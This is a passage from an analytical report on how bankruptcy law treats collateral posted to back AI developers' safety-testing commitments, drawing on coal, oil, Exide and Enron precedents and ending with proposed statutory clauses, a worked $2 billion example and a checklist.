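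California was offered a similar trust for Vernon, with about $2.6 million of new money, but refused to give the releases. On 16 October 2020 the bankruptcy judge approved Exide's plan anyway. DTSC's *Exide Technologies, LLC Bankruptcy Proceedings* (2020), a fact sheet from the state's toxic substances regulator, says the order allowed Exide to abandon the site and released Exide and some of its investors and creditors from liability for the contamination. Governor Gavin Newsom said the court had decided that the lead posed no imminent harm to the public. That question mattered because Midlantic restricts abandonment mainly in cases of imminent harm.

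The regulator appealed, but about a week after the ruling it announced that a trust would take over the site after all, according to Claims Journal (2020). The state could still use the $26.5 million. The Justice Department had said that California would have access to it even if Exide abandoned the property.

The bankruptcy left the posted security intact but eliminated most of what California might have recovered beyond it. A safety institute should likewise assume it will collect only the posted sum.

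| Company and obligation | Amount of the obligation | Outside security at filing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, mine cleanup | $655 million of self-bonds | None for this sum | Priority for under 20 percent; replaced in Wyoming but not fully in West Virginia |
| Arch, mine cleanup | $485.5 million of self-bonds | None for this sum | Priority for under 20 percent; full replacement on exit |
| Peabody, mine cleanup | $1.1 billion to $1.2 billion of self-bonds | None for this sum | Replacement on exit |
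| Alpha, black lung | $494 million left to the federal fund | $12 million | $7.4 million from the bankruptcy |
| James River, black lung | $141 million left to the federal fund | $0.4 million | About $0.4 million from the bankruptcy |
| Patriot, black lung | $230 million left to the federal fund | $15 million | No bankruptcy payment reported |
| Exide, Vernon plant | Over $270 million set aside by the state for homes alone | $26.5 million | The $26.5 million remained available |

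### How bonds changed behavior in Texas

These cases show what regulators collected after a failure, but not whether the security made companies more careful beforehand. The best evidence on that is *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019), a study of oil and gas companies in Texas.

A 2001 Texas law required every oil and gas operator to post a bond or similar security. Starting in March 2002, each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual license. The state had assigned the renewal months, so companies couldn't choose when to comply. This let Boomhower compare the output of companies that already had bonds with that of companies that had yet to renew. To study company exits and environmental damage, he compared the periods before and after the change.

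Many small companies left the industry. Across all companies, the chance of leaving at renewal rose from about 10 percent to 16 percent. The increase was concentrated among the smallest fifth, whose annual exit rate rose from 16.5 percent in 2001 to 28.3 percent in 2002, then fell to 8.4 percent. Among the largest fifth, the rate was about 7 percent in both 2001 and 2002. The smaller companies that stayed cut production by about 5 percent when they became bonded. Boomhower found no measurable drop in production at renewal in the surrounding years, which suggests that the bonds caused the cut.

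Environmental results improved too. Companies leaving the industry abandoned about 16 unplugged wells a month before the requirement and about three afterwards, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*. Violations of state rules fell by about 23 percent. Another change at the same time could explain these improvements, but the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that small companies' violations of water protection rules fell while large companies' violations hardly changed. A general change in enforcement would probably have affected both.

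The bonds were too small to pay for much cleanup. Texas required operators to post between $25,000 and $250,000, depending on how many wells they had. But a surety had to agree to write the bond, and it would charge more or refuse if a company looked likely to abandon its wells. The companies with the worst environmental records tended to leave the industry, and larger companies with better records took over most of their production. The state benefited mainly because it had fewer abandoned wells to plug, whether or not it collected on a bond.

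This screening can also drive out careful companies that lack the cash for a bond. Boomhower found that some high-cost production disappeared, but he thought that production might have done society more harm than good.

Companies may also escape responsibility by selling their assets. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that American oil and gas companies often transfer wells, and that low-revenue wells are especially likely to go to companies with lower revenue. Transferred wells produce about as much in later years as similar wells, but their owners are less likely to plug them. An AI developer could similarly move a risky model to a thinly funded affiliate, so a safety agreement should require the developer's collateral to stay in place until the new owner has posted its own.

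### How far the comparison with AI goes

The lesson about timing applies most directly to AI. An institute that asked a struggling developer for $2 billion in collateral would face the same choice as the coal regulators. The developer's managers would warn of bankruptcy, and investors and customers would probably support them. A developer's size is no substitute for collateral, since Alpha, Arch and Peabody were among the largest coal companies in the country when they failed.

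The amount of collateral is harder to set for AI than for mining. Engineers can measure a mine and estimate the cost of refilling it, although the black lung figures show that even experienced agencies can badly misjudge future costs. Nobody has comparable data on the cost of releasing an untested model. A fixed forfeiture avoids the need for that estimate, but courts will not enforce it if they find that it is a penalty.

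It is also harder to prove that an AI developer has broken its commitment. A mining company's cleanup duty falls due when it stops mining, and anyone can see whether the pit is still there. An AI developer could break its commitment while it is growing quickly and has plenty of money for lawyers. A clear trigger and an independent certificate therefore matter more for AI than for coal.

An early breach has one advantage for the beneficiary, who may be able to collect before the developer becomes insolvent. A coal regulator, by contrast, usually needs the bond only after the company has stopped work and run out of money. A safety institute would give up this advantage if it delayed a claim to preserve good relations with the developer.

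Money is also less useful after an AI breach. A state that receives a coal bond late can still restore the land, but a $2 billion payment can't retrieve model weights that a developer has released and other people have copied. Safety collateral therefore has to work mainly by preventing the breach, which makes the Texas study more relevant to AI than the recovery figures are.

However, the Texas results don't show that a small bond would influence a frontier developer. The law hardly affected the largest oil companies, which could already afford to plug their wells and could easily obtain bonds. Similarly, a $200 million bond might keep a financially weak AI company from making promises it can't afford to keep, but have little effect on OpenAI or Anthropic.

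Coal regulators also controlled the companies' permits, as the NRC controlled FirstEnergy's licenses, so they could insist on new security as a condition of leaving bankruptcy. A private safety institute, as a creditor, could only object to the developer's plan.

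## What legislation can add

A contract binds only the people who sign it, so no safety agreement can change what the developer's other creditors are entitled to in a bankruptcy. Even if the agreement is well drafted, the rule against penalties can make most of a large forfeiture unenforceable, and the preference rules can undo a transfer of extra collateral made shortly before bankruptcy. If the collateral doesn't cover what the developer owes, the agreement gives the institute no priority for the rest. It also usually doesn't bind a buyer of the model weights, and it can't force an unwilling developer to post collateral.

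Legislation could fix these problems, but a state can fix only some of them. In *Butner v. United States* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that state law generally decides who owns what in a bankruptcy. A state can therefore create a trust, require a bond, or make a forfeiture enforceable even if it exceeds the loss. Only Congress can change what enters the estate, what the automatic stay covers, which transfers the estate can recover, and who collects first. A state can't get around these limits by creating a lien that first takes effect when the debtor becomes insolvent or files for bankruptcy, because section 545 of the Bankruptcy Code lets the trustee cancel such a lien.

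Congress has already used its power to protect produce sellers, commodity traders, holders of digital dollars and derivatives dealers.

### The produce sellers' trust

A farm that delivers lettuce to a wholesaler on credit can't take it back a month later. If the wholesaler failed, a bank with a lien on its inventory and receivables would normally take both, including money from lettuce the wholesaler never paid for. In 1984 Congress amended the Perishable Agricultural Commodities Act (PACA) to prevent this. Under the amended act, the wholesaler holds the produce, anything made from it and the proceeds in trust until its suppliers are paid in full.

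Produce wholesalers mix goods and money from many sellers, which would defeat many ordinary trusts. The Perishable Agricultural Commodities Act (PACA) regulation in the eCFR allows this mixing and describes a "nonsegregated 'floating' trust". A seller has to prove only the amount of its claim and that a pool containing produce assets exists, according to the National Agricultural Law Center. Those assets stay out of the bankruptcy estate, so the seller collects from them ahead of every other creditor, including a bank with a lien. USDA's *PACA Trust* explains that a licensed seller can preserve this right by printing a prescribed notice on its invoices.

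PACA can't protect safety collateral because it covers only fruit and vegetables, and the reasoning behind it fits AI poorly. The law protects a farm that supplied the goods the bank would otherwise take. A testing institute hasn't supplied the developer's chips or revenue, so a floating trust over them would take property that lenders had paid for. A floating trust over a fixed sum would be easier to defend.

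A state could create part of this protection. Several states treat money that a building contractor receives as a trust for its subcontractors, and in *Selby v. Ford Motor Co.* (1979) the Sixth Circuit honored Michigan's version in a bankruptcy. But a court might still require the beneficiary of a state trust to trace its money in the ordinary way, so a state should also require that the money be kept in a separate account.

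### Commodity customers

Futures are contracts to buy or sell something later at a fixed price, and people who trade them deposit money with a broker to cover possible losses. The U.S. Code (1998) requires the broker to treat that money as belonging to the customers and to account for it separately. The broker may pool customers' money but may not mix it with the firm's.

If the broker fails, section 766(h) of the Bankruptcy Code gives customers the customer property in proportion to their claims, after only the cost of administering that property. This priority matters when somebody has broken the rule on separate accounts. The broker MF Global collapsed in 2011 with a shortfall of about $1.6 billion in customer funds, and its trustee did not finish repaying customers in full until 2014.

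Safety collateral doesn't qualify for this protection either, because the developer deposits its own money and the beneficiary isn't a customer. Congress would have to create a similar priority. A state could require separate accounts and frequent reports from the custodian, and a properly drafted trust would then provide most of the same protection.

### Stablecoin reserves

The closest model is the U.S. *GENIUS Act* (2025), which regulates payment stablecoins, digital tokens that the issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount such as $1. Issuers must hold at least one dollar of permitted reserves for each dollar of stablecoins, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026). These provisions take effect no later than 18 January 2027 (Liskow, *The GENIUS Act Seeks to Provide a Framework for Stablecoin Regulation*).

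The Act changes three parts of bankruptcy law:

- **The estate.** Required reserves don't enter it. Under the U.S. Code's *Treatment of payment stablecoin issuers in insolvency proceedings*, holders share the reserves in proportion to their claims, ahead of other creditors.
- **The stay.** It applies to the reserves anyway. The court can lift it if there are reserves to distribute, and must use its best efforts to start payments within 14 days of the hearing.
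- **The payment order.** If the reserves fall short of the legal requirement, holders have first priority in the estate for the missing amount, even ahead of the costs of the bankruptcy.

The stay is an awkward compromise because it halts payment from money that the estate doesn't own, a mismatch that Hogan Lovells' *Making way for stablecoin* pointed out before the bill passed. But a short pause gives the court time to check whether there is enough for everyone. A pause is less necessary for safety collateral with a single beneficiary.

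Holders' priority for a shortfall is weaker than it looks. Hogan Lovells describes it as a priority in the issuer's unencumbered assets, so lenders keep whatever their liens cover. Credit Slips' *Sorry to Break It to You Geniuses* (2025) argues that holders would really rank fifth. Lawyers and accountants also won't work on a case if putting holders ahead of administrative costs leaves no money to pay them. Klaros' *A little short of GENIUS* suggests making issuers fund the costs of a possible insolvency in advance.

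None of these three changes covers an AI developer's collateral, and a state can't copy them because they all amend the federal Bankruptcy Code. Congress could extend them to safety collateral in a few paragraphs of legislation.

### Derivatives

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate or another company's default. If one party files for bankruptcy, sections 362(b)(17) and 560 of the Bankruptcy Code allow the other to end the swap because of the filing and sell the collateral without the court's permission. Section 546(g) also lets that party keep collateral it received even the day before the filing, unless the debtor actually intended to defraud creditors. Other sections give similar rights to parties to futures, repurchase agreements and some other financial contracts.

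These exemptions would fix the problem of late top-ups. In the earlier example, the institute would probably have to return the $1 billion that the developer added after its downgrade, whereas a swap dealer could keep it.

A court would probably not treat a safety agreement as a swap, even if the parties called it one. The Bankruptcy Code's definition covers a list of contracts and similar ones that people regularly trade in derivatives markets, and nobody regularly trades contracts on whether a developer will skip a safety test. Congress, not a state, would have to add safety collateral to the Code's exemptions.

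Congress should copy only part of this model. Congress created the exemptions because it feared that freezing one firm's contracts would spread losses to others. In *The Derivatives Market's Payment Priorities as Financial Crisis Accelerator* (2011), law professor Mark Roe argued that the exemptions also make dealers less careful about whom they trade with, since they expect to collect whatever happens. A right to demand unlimited cash from a weakening developer would also encourage collateral calls like those made by W&T Offshore's sureties.

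### Canada's duty to clean up first

Canadian courts have reached a result similar to a priority without creating one. They started from the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Newfoundland and Labrador v. AbitibiBowater Inc* (2012). The province had ordered a bankrupt newsprint maker to clean up five polluted sites it had left behind, three of which the province had expropriated. The company argued that the orders were really claims for money, which an insolvency court could reduce like any other debt.

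The Court agreed by seven votes to two. A regulator's order is a claim if:

1. the debtor has a debt, liability or obligation to a creditor;
2. it arose before the insolvency case; and
3. a court can put a monetary value on it.

The third condition decided the case. The majority thought it sufficiently certain that the province would do the work itself and send the company the bill. Chief Justice McLachlin dissented because the province had taken hardly any steps to do so and might have left most of the sites contaminated.

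The Supreme Court of Canada reached the opposite result in *Orphan Well Association v. Grant Thornton Ltd* (2019), usually known as *Redwater*. Redwater was an Alberta oil and gas company that went bankrupt in 2015 with over a hundred wells, pipelines and facilities. Most of its wells were dry, and dismantling them would have cost millions of dollars more than they were worth. The trustee wanted to disown the dry wells and sell the productive ones to pay the creditors. Alberta's energy regulator ordered the trustee to dismantle the disowned wells.

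The Court ruled for the regulator, five to two. The clean-up was a duty Redwater owed to the public and nearby landowners as a condition of its licenses, not a debt. Bennett Jones' *The Supreme Court of Canada Rules in Orphan Well Case* explains that enforcing this duty didn't make the regulator a creditor. The cost was also too uncertain to value as a claim. The proceeds from Redwater's assets therefore had to go to the clean-up before any creditor, including its secured lender, could collect. An American regulator can often enforce such an order despite the stay, but it generally can't make a lender's collateral pay for the work.

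Norton Rose Fulbright (2019) thought that regulators in other industries could probably use *Redwater*. If Canadian law licensed frontier developers and required them to test each model and delete weights they could no longer guard, a regulator could argue that a bankrupt developer's estate must pay for the testing and deletion before paying creditors. But a bill for a $2 billion forfeiture looks like an ordinary debt under the *AbitibiBowater* test, so *Redwater* would help the regulator enforce the safety commitment but not collect the money backing it.

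A private institute would get less help. Qualex-Landmark Towers had bought land next to another company's property and wanted its environmental claim to come ahead of the neighbor's mortgages. Alberta's Court of Appeal refused in 2024. Bright, Cameron and colleagues (2024) explain in *Qualex-Landmark* that the court limited *Redwater* to regulators in formal insolvency proceedings.

### England and the place of the main case

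English law is more willing to enforce private arrangements, including the Lehman Brothers clause mentioned earlier. In the UK Supreme Court's *Belmont Park Investments PTY Limited v BNY Corporate Trustee Services Limited* (2011), investors had bought notes from a company that Lehman set up, and a trustee held the investments bought with their money. Under a swap, a Lehman subsidiary had first claim on those investments until it defaulted.

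The anti-deprivation rule, which the Canadian court applied in Chandos, dates from 18th-century England. The UK Supreme Court upheld Lehman's clause, which had appeared to breach the rule, because depriving creditors was not a main purpose of the deal. In support of that view, a wide range of defaults could trigger the clause, many of them unconnected with insolvency.

The Court rejected the investors' argument that the subsidiary's right was limited from the beginning and that bankruptcy therefore took nothing from it. Lord Collins answered that if this argument succeeded, anyone could avoid the rule by drafting property rights that way. He gave more weight to who had supplied the money, since in substance the investors had provided the collateral themselves.

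A developer that funds its own safety collateral therefore has a weaker case than Lehman's investors did. Its case would be stronger if an outside investor supplied the money and was entitled to get it back. A forfeiture triggered only by a safety breach shouldn't engage the anti-deprivation rule, because the developer's bankruptcy isn't the trigger. English insolvency law can still undo some preferences and some transfers made at too low a price.

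Choosing English law for the agreement wouldn't alone keep a California developer's collateral under English rules. The Lehman subsidiary had filed in New York, where a judge refused to enforce the same clause, so the trustee faced contradictory rulings from two countries. An American bankruptcy estate includes the debtor's property anywhere in the world, and an institute with staff or bank accounts in the United States can't safely ignore an American judge. Keeping the fund in London might still help, because the estate might have to sue again in England. The UK Supreme Court held in *Rubin v Eurofinance* (2012) that English courts don't automatically enforce foreign judgments recovering preferences.

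A foreign developer's main bankruptcy case will usually be in the country where it has its center of main interests, which courts presume to be the location of its registered office. American courts can recognize that case under chapter 15 of the Bankruptcy Code and stay action against the developer's property in the United States, while the foreign court decides most questions of payment. So *Redwater* might help a Toronto developer's regulator but would not help a San Francisco developer's. However, a foreign company with property in the United States can often file for chapter 11 instead, so the parties should draft the collateral agreement to survive under both the developer's home law and American law.

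### What lenders would say

#### Dearer credit

Lenders charge more, or lend less, if someone else collects first. After *Redwater*, Torys' *SCC says orphan wells cannot be ignored* (2019) advised lenders to consider how much to reduce their normal lending values to allow for clean-up costs. Mondaq's *The Supreme Court Weighs In on Receivers Obligations for Orphan Wells* warned that the decision could make it much harder for oil companies to borrow from major banks. These were predictions about an uncertain cost that might exceed a company's whole value.

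Lenders can price a fixed sum much more easily. Suppose a developer with $40 billion of debt has a 2 percent chance each year of failing after a breach. A $2 billion priority would cost its lenders at most $40 million a year on average, or a tenth of a percentage point of interest. Lenders might demand more than that for an unfamiliar risk.

The more basic reply is that credit was too cheap before. Landowner Law (2017) quotes an argument from the 2017 appeal in *Redwater*, apparently from the dissent, that counting clean-up duties "values accurately the assets available for distribution" and doesn't reorder creditors. That reasoning is strongest for work the developer must do before anyone can safely use the weights, and weaker for a forfeiture, which the legislature has chosen to impose for breaking a promise.

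#### Hidden priority

PACA shows why lenders dislike priorities they can't see. A bank may accept a loan repayment from a wholesaler and learn later that the money belonged to unpaid farmers. Himmelberg and Stabbe (1990) defended the sellers' position in *The 1984 PACA Amendments after Six Years*, whose subtitle mentions "Lenders' Disgust". Berube (1992), in *Third Party Recipients of PACA Trust Assets*, rejected their view that recipients should be strictly liable. He proposed applying ordinary trust law, which generally protects someone who gave value without knowing of the breach of trust.

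Congress later gave lenders some protection in a similar trust for livestock sellers. When an unpaid seller claims the trust, the dealer has 15 business days to notify anyone with a recorded lien on the livestock, according to a summary of the U.S. Code. That notice comes after the lender has made its loan, whereas a public register of safety collateral could warn lenders beforehand. The register would cost little to run because a developer would post collateral rarely and in large amounts.

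#### Creditors who never agreed

A bank can charge more interest if safety costs will be paid before its loan, but an employee, a small supplier or someone the model has injured usually can't make up for that risk. The majority in AbitibiBowater made this objection when it warned that paying for a clean-up ahead of other creditors would replace the polluter-pays principle with a "third-party-pay" principle.

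The priority would harm other unsecured creditors, but a cap would limit their losses. In the earlier example, unsecured creditors shared $20 billion and received 20 cents on the dollar. If $2 billion of their $100 billion in claims were paid first, the others would receive 18.4 cents on the dollar. A supplier with a $1 million claim would lose about $16,000.

Secured lending already does this on a far larger scale. In *The Uneasy Case for the Priority of Secured Claims in Bankruptcy* (1996), the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried argued that liens let companies and their banks shift losses onto creditors who can't adjust their terms. That doesn't justify adding another priority, but it leaves banks poorly placed to raise the objection. A legislature can address the objection by keeping wages ahead of any priority for missing collateral and by letting people injured by the breach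 claim whatever the beneficiary doesn't need.

The case is strongest for protecting money that the developer set aside publicly while it was solvent, since later creditors could see that this money was unavailable to them. A broad priority over the rest of the company's assets would surprise more creditors and give the developer less reason to fund the collateral in advance.

### Clauses for a safety collateral statute

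| Suggested clause | Problem it addresses | Who can enact it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer may not release a covered model until it has posted the required sum in an outside trust, letter of credit or surety bond. Its own promise, or an affiliate's, does not count. | Developers needn't offer collateral, and self-bonds fail with the developer | A state or Congress |
| The developer forfeits the stated sum for a certified breach, whatever the beneficiary's loss. | The contract rule against penalties | A state; Congress for the Bankruptcy Code's low rank for penalties |
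| Registered collateral is not property of the estate. The developer's refund right is, with all its conditions. | Disputes over who owns the fund | Congress |
| The stay does not prevent payment on the evaluator's certificate. | Delay | Congress |
| Unless the developer intended to defraud creditors, the estate may not recover collateral posted on dates or by a formula registered in advance. | Preferences and constructive fraudulent transfers | Congress |
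| If the developer posted less than the law required, the beneficiary has priority for the difference, after wages and case costs. | An underfunded trust | Congress |
| Anyone who acquires the model must post collateral before releasing it. | Buyers who ignore the commitment | A state or Congress |
| A public register lists the amount, the holder, the expiry date and the top-up formula. | Hidden priority | A state or Congress |
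| The developer deposits a separate sum for the evaluator, the trustee and the security of the weights during a bankruptcy. | A case with no money to run it | A state or Congress |

The registered formula for top-ups should depend on things like the number of models or the cost of testing, not on the developer's cash or credit rating.

The clause on buyers should apply to whoever controls the model, not only to whoever trained it. Otherwise an investment fund could buy the weights and avoid the duty, as it might under SB 53. A state can regulate what a buyer does after the sale, even if the bankruptcy court sold the weights free of the old developer's promise. The duty also has to be a condition of releasing models. If the state used it to collect old forfeitures, the state would risk the problem the FCC had with NextWave.

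A state could remove much of the penalty problem without Congress if the developer funds the trust in full before release. If state law requires collateral before release, the developer posts the deposit in exchange for permission to release its model, much as a coal company posts a bond to get a permit. If the law also authorizes forfeiture of the full $2 billion, the developer can't use the contract rule against penalties to demand part of it back from an outside trust, and its bankruptcy estate normally has no better right than the developer had. The state would need Congress to protect late top-ups or to put the beneficiary ahead of other creditors for money that the developer never posted.

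## One developer, five ways of posting two billion dollars

An invented case shows what these rules are worth in dollars. The developer's finances and the waiting times are assumed, but most of the fees and premiums come from published sources.

A developer promises a testing institute that it won't release a model until an independent evaluator has delivered a signed report. If it breaks the promise, it forfeits $2 billion. Three years later it releases the model early, but still runs out of money and files for chapter 11. Its assets sell for $25 billion. Of that, $5 billion goes to repaying new loans and covering the costs of the case, and $10 billion goes to secured lenders. The remaining $10 billion is shared among $100 billion of unsecured claims, including the forfeiture, so unsecured creditors get 10 cents on the dollar.

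The $25 billion excludes any collateral the developer has posted. A developer that posted none has spent the $2 billion on its business. The institute can prove a loss of $200 million, as in the earlier examples. In this example, a state statute authorizes the full forfeiture, so the contract rule against penalties doesn't apply. No state appears to have such a statute yet, and the results without one are much worse.

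Claims of $100 billion are plausible for a large developer. Anthropic expects its computing deals with SpaceX's AI unit to cost about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. At that rate, payments would pass $100 billion in under three years. Anthropic also warns that slower growth could strain its liquidity, because its revenue depends on usage while many of its costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. But the invented developer is in far worse shape than Anthropic, which still had most of the $141 billion it had raised, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

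### What each instrument pays

With a self-bond, the institute is an ordinary unsecured creditor. It gets 10 cents on the dollar, or $200 million, perhaps two years after the filing. If the case moves to chapter 7, the forfeiture ranks last as a penalty and pays nothing, though the institute could still collect about $20 million on its provable loss.

A pledged account gives the institute a lien on $2 billion of cash, but the developer still owns the cash. In chapter 7, section 724(a), in the U.S. Code's *Treatment of certain liens*, would leave the institute only $200 million. A chapter 11 plan could leave it the full $2 billion. But if any creditors voted against the plan, they would have to receive at least as much as they would in chapter 7, so the business would have to be worth at least $1.8 billion more in chapter 11 than in a liquidation. The institute might wait a year for its money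 while the developer asks the court for permission to spend it.

An independent trust pays the full $2 billion, perhaps a month after the filing if the trustee wants a comfort order first. A letter of credit should pay $2 billion in about two weeks, since the bank has seven business days to examine the documents. An on-demand surety bond also pays $2 billion, perhaps in two months if the surety doesn't contest the claim.

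Without the statute, the choice of instrument matters much less, because the institute can enforce a claim only for its $200 million loss. A self-bond would pay 10 cents on the dollar, or $20 million. The other four would each leave the institute with about $200 million, because the estate could demand the excess back from the trust or the institute, and a surety could refuse to pay the excess unless it had waived the defense. The gap between the worst and best instruments shrinks from $1.8 billion to $180 million. A developer would then have little reason to lock up $2 billion when a $200 million trust would give the institute the same protection.

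### Posting the collateral 60 or 200 days before the filing

Now suppose the developer posts its collateral after it has become insolvent. A bank or surety would be very unlikely to accept such a customer without full cash backing, so assume that either one takes $2 billion of the developer's cash.

If the developer made its promise three years earlier and posts the collateral 60 days before filing, the estate can recover the collateral as a preference. The institute gives up the pledge or the trust fund and becomes an unsecured creditor again. The recovered money raises the pool for unsecured creditors to $12 billion, so the institute gets 12 cents on the dollar, or $240 million. The institute does no better with a letter of credit, because it has to repay the estate for an indirect preference. The same reasoning probably applies to a surety bond.

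If the developer posts the collateral for the same earlier promise 200 days before filing, the 90-day period has passed and the institute recovers as much as if it had been funded at signing. But if the institute is an insider, the period is one year, and its recovery falls back to $240 million.

If the developer makes a new promise and posts the collateral the same day, the estate has to rely on fraudulent transfer law instead. Posting 60 or 200 days before filing falls within section 548's two-year period, so the result depends on what the developer received in return.

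If the court finds reasonably equivalent value, the institute keeps $2 billion. If it finds that the developer received no value, the estate can cancel the promise along with the transfer. The institute then has no claim to file and gets nothing for the forfeiture, whereas an old promise left it with 12 cents on the dollar. With a letter of credit or bond, the estate might pursue the bank or surety, as well as the institute, for the developer's cash. The same finding would not harm collateral that the developer posted three years earlier, when it was financially healthy.

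An institute that holds an old unfunded promise should still accept late collateral. If the developer has an even chance of staying out of bankruptcy for more than 90 days, the collateral is worth about $1.12 billion on average, which is halfway between $2 billion and $240 million. Refusing it would leave the institute with $200 million if the developer fails. But the institute should leave the money untouched until the 90 days have passed.

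### When the bank fails or the surety refuses

If the bank fails before the institute draws on the letter of credit, the FDIC can repudiate the letter, as it did to Lexon. The institute would then get only the $200 million from its claim against the developer. If four banks each issued a $500 million letter, as suggested earlier, the failure of one would cost the institute only about $450 million.

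Enron's collapse allows a rare comparison between letters of credit and surety bonds, because the company used both in similar deals. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2002) reported that one or the other backed Enron's promises to Chase. After Enron failed, the banks that had issued the letters of credit refused to pay on much the same grounds as the sureties.

The sureties' case took about a year. The judge who declined to order immediate payment set a trial for December 2002, Insurance Journal (2002) reported. The jury would have had to either void the bonds or order full payment with interest, about $1.2 billion, according to Business Insurance's *Bank insurers settle Enron surety dispute* (2003). All 11 sureties instead settled for about 60 percent of the $965 million principal, according to Insurance Journal's *J.P. Morgan Settles Surety Cases with All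 11 Companies* (2003). That is roughly $579 million, or 48 percent of what J.P. Morgan would have received if it had won.

The letter of credit took longer but produced a better result. ICC (2004) reported in August of that year that a British court had ordered the banks behind the $165 million letter to honor it. By then, more than two and a half years had passed since Enron's bankruptcy filing. The assumption that a letter of credit pays in two weeks therefore depends on the bank not alleging fraud. J.P. Morgan seems to have blamed the bonds more than the letter. Early in the dispute, one of its executives said the bank would be unlikely to use surety bonds as collateral again, according to *JP Morgan accuses WestLB on $165m Enron swap*.

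If the invented developer's surety fights for two years and then pays in full without interest, the $2 billion is worth about $1.85 billion at the filing date at a 4 percent discount rate. A settlement at 60 percent after two years would bring $1.2 billion, worth about $1.11 billion at filing. The institute would also have to pay its lawyers. It might accept less than J.P. Morgan did, because it needs money for testing and monitoring and can't easily wait. If it lost in court, it could still claim against the developer's estate, unless the surety had won by showing there was no breach.

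### What the collateral costs each year

#### A trust or a pledged account

Suppose the developer's investors expect a return of 15 percent and Treasury bills pay 4 percent. Locking up $2 billion then costs

$2 billion × (15% − 4%) = $220 million a year.

A pledged account costs the same as a trust and protects the institute less, so there is little reason to choose one.

The earlier estimate of $90 million for a trust used an 8.5 percent borrowing rate. The higher figure suits a developer that has to sell shares to replace the money, but finance theory suggests it may overstate the cost. Investors demand a 15 percent return because AI is a risky business, and Treasury bills carry almost none of that risk. A company that holds more of them is safer, so its investors should accept a slightly lower return. On this view, the true cost comes mainly from the chance of losing the deposit.

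That argument works best for a company that can raise money at any time. Anthropic already keeps billions in short-term investments, so it would lose very little income by moving $2 billion of them into a trust. For a developer that investors have stopped funding, even 15 percent might be too low, because the same $2 billion could keep it operating for several months. The $220 million estimate fits a developer between the two.

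#### A letter of credit

The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which regulates offshore oil leases, uses an annual charge of 1.75 percent for an undrawn letter of credit in its *Initial Regulatory Impact Analysis*. The figure comes from a 2018 study by the consultants Scully Capital. At that rate, a $2 billion letter costs $35 million a year. Each dollar of cash backing adds 11 cents a year, so a fully backed letter costs $255 million a year, more than a trust.

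A bank might issue the letter of credit without cash collateral for a developer rated BB−, but it would probably want substantial backing from one rated B−. If the bank pays $2 billion on an unsecured letter, it recovers 10 cents on the dollar from the estate and loses $1.8 billion. A $35 million fee covers the expected loss only if the chance that the developer both breaks its promise and fails is below about 1.9 percent a year. BOEM's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026) gives average one-year default rates of 0.87 percent for companies rated BB− and 8.73 percent for those rated B−. The chance of a loss is lower than these rates because some developers will default without first breaking their safety promise.

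#### A surety bond

The Scully Capital rates for surety bonds depend heavily on the company's credit. Companies rated BB+ to B− pay premiums of 2 to 3 percent and post collateral for 25 to 35 percent of the bond. On a $2 billion bond, the premium is $40 million to $60 million, and posting the collateral in cash adds $55 million to $77 million, for a total of $95 million to $137 million. Companies rated CCC+ or below pay 5 to 7 percent and post 50 to 75 percent, for a total of $210 million to $305 million. A surety bond can therefore cost a company with very weak credit more than a trust would.

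BOEM gets lower totals because it assumes that companies give their sureties letters of credit instead of cash. It puts the cost for a company without a credit rating at about 4.1 percent, which would be $82 million a year on $2 billion. OpenAI has no rating, so this is probably the most useful single figure for a developer like it, though a bank could still demand cash as collateral for the letter.

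Other evidence suggests both lower and higher costs. At W&T Offshore's rate, the cost would be $32 million. BOEM's 2026 proposal estimates that $7.02 billion of assurance from companies below investment grade would cost $566.65 million a year, or 8.1 percent. At that rate, the cost would be $161 million. BOEM was arguing for cutting most of that assurance, so a high estimate helped its case. W&T's rate is low partly because its sureties hadn't yet obtained the cash they later demanded. For companies rated BB+ to BB−, the 2026 estimate is 4.2 percent, close to the figure for an unrated company.

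These prices matter only if a surety company will write the bond. Mondaq's *Interior Department Announces Rule on Financial Assurance for Offshore Oil and Gas* reports that surety companies doubted the market could supply another $7 billion for the whole offshore industry. It estimates existing bonds to the federal government at $1.5 billion to $2 billion, so one AI developer seeking a $2 billion bond would need about as much as all those bonds combined.

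#### Combining instruments

The developer could put $500 million in a trust and get three $500 million letters of credit from unrelated banks. If the banks took no cash collateral, this would cost about $81 million a year, $55 million for the trust and $26 million for the letters. The trust would pay the institute's testing bills until the banks paid. If one bank failed, the institute would still collect about $1.55 billion.

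### Recovery, delay and cost

The recoveries in the table assume that the developer posted the collateral when it made the promise, while it was still financially healthy, and that the statute makes the full forfeiture enforceable.

| Instrument | Recovery | Delay after filing | What could go wrong | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-bond | $200 million | 2 years | About $20 million in chapter 7, or nothing if the institute can't prove a loss | None |
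| Pledged account | Up to $2 billion | 1 year | $200 million in chapter 7 | $220 million |
| Independent trust | $2 billion | 1 month | A court finds that the developer kept control of the money | $220 million, plus the trustee's fee |
| Letter of credit | $2 billion | 2 weeks | $200 million if the bank fails | $35 million without cash backing; $255 million with full backing |
| Surety bond | $2 billion | 2 months | $1.2 billion after 2 years if the surety settles at 60 percent | $82 million if unrated; $210 million to $305 million if very weak and posting cash |

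A developer with good credit should probably choose letters of credit from several banks. One with weak credit should use a trust, because a bank or surety will want so much cash that the developer would get little for the fee.

### A checklist for judging a proposal

1. **How much of the forfeiture could the beneficiary enforce?** Without a statute, count only the loss it can prove.
2. **Who will hold the money on the day of the filing?** If the answer is the developer or a company it controls, expect a fight over the money, whatever the agreement calls the account.
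3. **Did the collateral arrive with the promise, while the developer could afford it?** Ask for the bank's record of the transfer and an independent solvency opinion from that time.
4. **What document releases the money?** An evaluator's certificate should be enough. If the beneficiary needs a court judgment or the developer's signature, it could wait years.
5. **Can the protection expire before the promise does?** The beneficiary must be able to draw the full sum if a bank or surety gives notice that it will leave.
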